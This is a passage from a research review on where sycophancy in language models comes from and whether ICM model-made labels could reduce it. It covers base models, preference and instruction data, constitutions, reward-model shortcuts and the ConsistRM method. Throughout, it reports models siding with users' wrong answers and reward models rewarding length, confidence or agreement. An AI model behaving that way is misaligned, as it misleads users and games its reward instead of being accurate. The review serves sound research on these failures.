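Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before this training began, so replacing the human raters at that stage would not remove it.

The high base-model scores on the first test seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models usually keep their answers when challenged. But the pushback in this test escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. The results are more similar when the user names another answer. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B, the base model behind Tülu 3, switched about half the time in Yao and colleagues' test, compared with 59% in this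 one. Base models also gave more malformed responses, which makes their scores less reliable.

These base models sided with users' opinions about 72% of the time, far more often than the OpenAI models that nostalgebraist tested. The gap may exist because the tests covered different topics and used different prompts, or because recent training text contains more conversations with assistants.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found some support for this. They tested 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 open models. In each test, they wrote an initial moral verdict for the model, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement originally made a reversal 24 percentage points more likely than the neutral remark did. The difference grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of instruction-style data entering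 the training mix.

Such data do not fully explain this. Another model, K2-Horizon, gave way from its earliest measured checkpoint. Apertus gave way much less until developers trained it on example answers, even though its earlier data included instruction-style text.

Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average scores could give in to pressure on different questions. For models trained on example answers, the base model's behaviour under pressure usually did little to predict which questions the finished assistant would give in on. The pattern formed during later training. Two assistants trained from the same base model, one on ICM labels and one on human labels, could therefore have equal sycophancy scores and still fail different users.

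The base model was more informative for five versions of OLMo that went straight to reinforcement learning. Knowing how it behaved under pressure removed 33–94% of the remaining error in predicting where they would give way. An assistant trained this way may therefore inherit more of the base model's particular weaknesses than one that first trains on example answers.

### Prompts and answers

The choice of prompts determines how often agreement looks like a good rule. In human labels from Chatbot Arena, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer's lead in agreeableness rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in hh-rlhf it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A developer who selected more high-stakes conversations would therefore strengthen the lean towards agreement in Chatbot Arena but weaken it in hh-rlhf.

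Another reason ICM could be sensitive to the mix of prompts is that each label helps the base model predict the others. If most users in the data are right, the base model could favour responses that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The published ICM experiments do not test this, because they do not compare different mixes of prompts.

The answers themselves can be biased, because the models that usually write them may already have learned from human preferences. If both answers in a preference pair flatter the user, ICM can at best choose the less flattering one. The reward model will then have few training examples in which a plain correction wins.

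There is better evidence that training data written by models can carry sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeable answers from disagreeable ones, and checked that moving the activations along it changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly different training datasets activated this direction. On average, example answers activated it about as strongly as preference data, but models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most strongly consisted of example answers.

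Models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable share of those examples, so raters could have influenced the data indirectly, even where preference training added little. In a preliminary check, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose answers come from Reddit users, scored lower than either kind of training data. That is consistent with model-written text being a source of the problem, but the datasets also differ in topic and style, and a high score does not prove that a dataset causes sycophancy.

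Replacing human labels with ICM labels does not remove this material. Blank and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that preference training on model-written pairs can increase sycophancy even when no human has labelled the pairs. Nobody has isolated this effect in a model trained on ICM labels.

### The task description

Words such as "helpful" and "supportive" can encourage agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the scores of an AI judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

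A direct instruction against sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, began with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They turned it into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving feedback that is too harsh, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of answers on these behaviours and ranked the same answers according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted a reward model of the form

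reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

choosing the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. To score sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt after the researchers had removed the user's opinion.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. When two answers scored the same on everything else, Gemma's rankings favoured the more sycophantic one, against the constitution's instructions. The difference among the three models shows that the choice of labeller mattered as well as the constitution.

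This is the closest evidence about combining model-made labels with a constitution, but it is imperfect for judging ICM. All three labellers had already gone through post-training, so Gemma's preference could have come from raters or from other assistants' answers, whereas an ICM labeller is a base model without that training. Gaebler and colleagues also used the models' rankings directly, without searching for labels that best predict one another. Repeating the experiment with Gemma's base model, with and without ICM, would separate the effects of these two differences.

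Their reward model does have a practical advantage over an ordinary one, because a developer can see and change its weight on sycophancy. ICM's labels have no such weight. When the researchers penalised sycophancy more heavily, the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user said they liked it. This also worked on kinds of text not used in training, although some dependence remained.

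### Shortcuts in the reward model

A reward model can learn shortcuts that nobody asked for, such as rewarding confidence in place of accuracy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, none of them trained on ICM labels. They found four biases that could affect an ICM-labelled model too:

- **Length.** The researchers compared wrong solutions to mathematics problems with correct ones, either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, chose it less often.
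- **Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Position.** Accuracy varied by 2–28% depending on where the correct option appeared in a list.
- **Agreement.** On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, it favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24–63% of the time.

Three of the reward models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but started from different language models. They favoured the user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time, which suggests that the starting model matters. Some of the variation may come from the filter, because each reward model was tested only on the questions it could answer.

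The researchers tried to remove each bias by finding the direction that represented it in the model's activations and subtracting it. This worked fairly well for length, confidence and position, but not for agreement. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

Fein and colleagues found weaker evidence that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. If a reward model and an assistant come from the same base model, the assistant could earn extra reward just for writing in a familiar style. Both Claude 4 Sonnet reward models shared a base model with their assistants, so this bias could have affected either one and does not by itself favour ICM.

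Correcting one shortcut can make another more attractive. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant with a penalty for long answers:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

At λ = 8, cutting a 20-token expression of doubt raises the assistant's score by 1.6 points. If the reward model also gives higher scores to confident answers, the cut raises the score further.

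Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training had caused neither change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these changes. The penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

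Sycophancy could still change in other cases. Across 14,375 pieces of advice from eight models, the team found that answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward for brevity might therefore favour endorsement, at least in personal advice.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. The outcome depends on what the assistant writes once it trains against the new reward, which depends partly on what the assistant was like before that training. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to show that the bias was gone.

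Their theorem covers changes to a single feature of a reward, whereas ICM replaces all the labels. But a developer comparing ICM with human labels faces a similar measurement problem, because the RewardBench score could rise even if one bias has replaced another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing assistants trained from at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

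### Why the consistency rule cannot correct a liking for length

ICM's rule against contradictory labels does offer some protection against position bias. Suppose a labeller reads each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and each time judges whether the first answer is better. Let q be how much better A is than B, ℓ the advantage A gets from being longer, and p the advantage of coming first. The log-odds of "True" are then:

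A first: q + ℓ + p

B first: −q − ℓ + p

If A is slightly worse but much longer, q might be −0.5 and ℓ might be 1. With a strong position bias of p = 2, the two log-odds are 2.5 and 1.5, so both claims are labelled "True", which breaks the rule. A simple repair keeps the claim with the higher log-odds, so A wins. The position bias adds equally to both values and cancels out, but the length bias remains because A is longer in either order, so the final labels are consistent but wrong.

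A bias toward agreeable or confident answers would survive in the same way, since swapping the answers doesn't change how agreeable or confident they are. Even position bias can survive if the two claims show the answers in the same order and differ only in wording, because a labeller that always chose the first answer shown would never contradict itself.

### Learning from past judgements

*ConsistRM* (April 2026) presents a method related to ICM, but its published tests reveal little about sycophancy. Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu trained reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Their method makes its own labels by checking whether a model's judgements stay consistent over time, whereas ICM checks whether labels on different examples predict one another.

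For each pair of answers, the model writes eight critiques, each ending in a vote of +1 or −1. The method averages the votes, adds the average of the labels it gave that pair in earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. If the total is zero, the pair gets no label that round. Reinforcement learning then rewards critiques whose votes match the new label, with a small bonus for those most similar to the others.

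The team compared this with reinforcement learning on human labels and with a simpler method that uses only the current majority vote. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RM-Bench partly tests whether style biases a reward model's scores.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| Human labels | 72.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
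| Current majority vote | 71.7 | 85.3 | 77.4 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 | 85.6 | 78.3 |

ConsistRM did slightly better on average than training on human labels, and about the same on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Removing the memory of earlier labels lowered the average score by 3.2 points, more than removing any other part. The researchers still used human labels before training, to discard pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times.

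ConsistRM reduced position bias in a 4-billion-parameter model. On two benchmarks, a judgement counted as correct only if the model made it with the answers in both orders. The model's average score rose from 59.9 to 65.2 after ConsistRM training, compared with 61.3 after training on human labels.

The memory could preserve other biases. Suppose a model first prefers the more flattering answer, so the pair's stored label is +1. If all eight votes favour the other answer in the next round, the total is −1 + 1 = 0, and the pair gets no label. The label can change in the following round because the stored average has fallen to 0.5. Correcting a label therefore takes sustained disagreement with the first judgement, which is unlikely if the model consistently favours flattery. The labels improved from 80% to 91.5% accuracy during training, so many early mistakes were not permanent.

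Liang and colleagues report no test of sycophancy, and they did not use the reward model to train an assistant. They report that the method shortened the model's own critiques, but this does not show whether the model prefers longer answers from an assistant.
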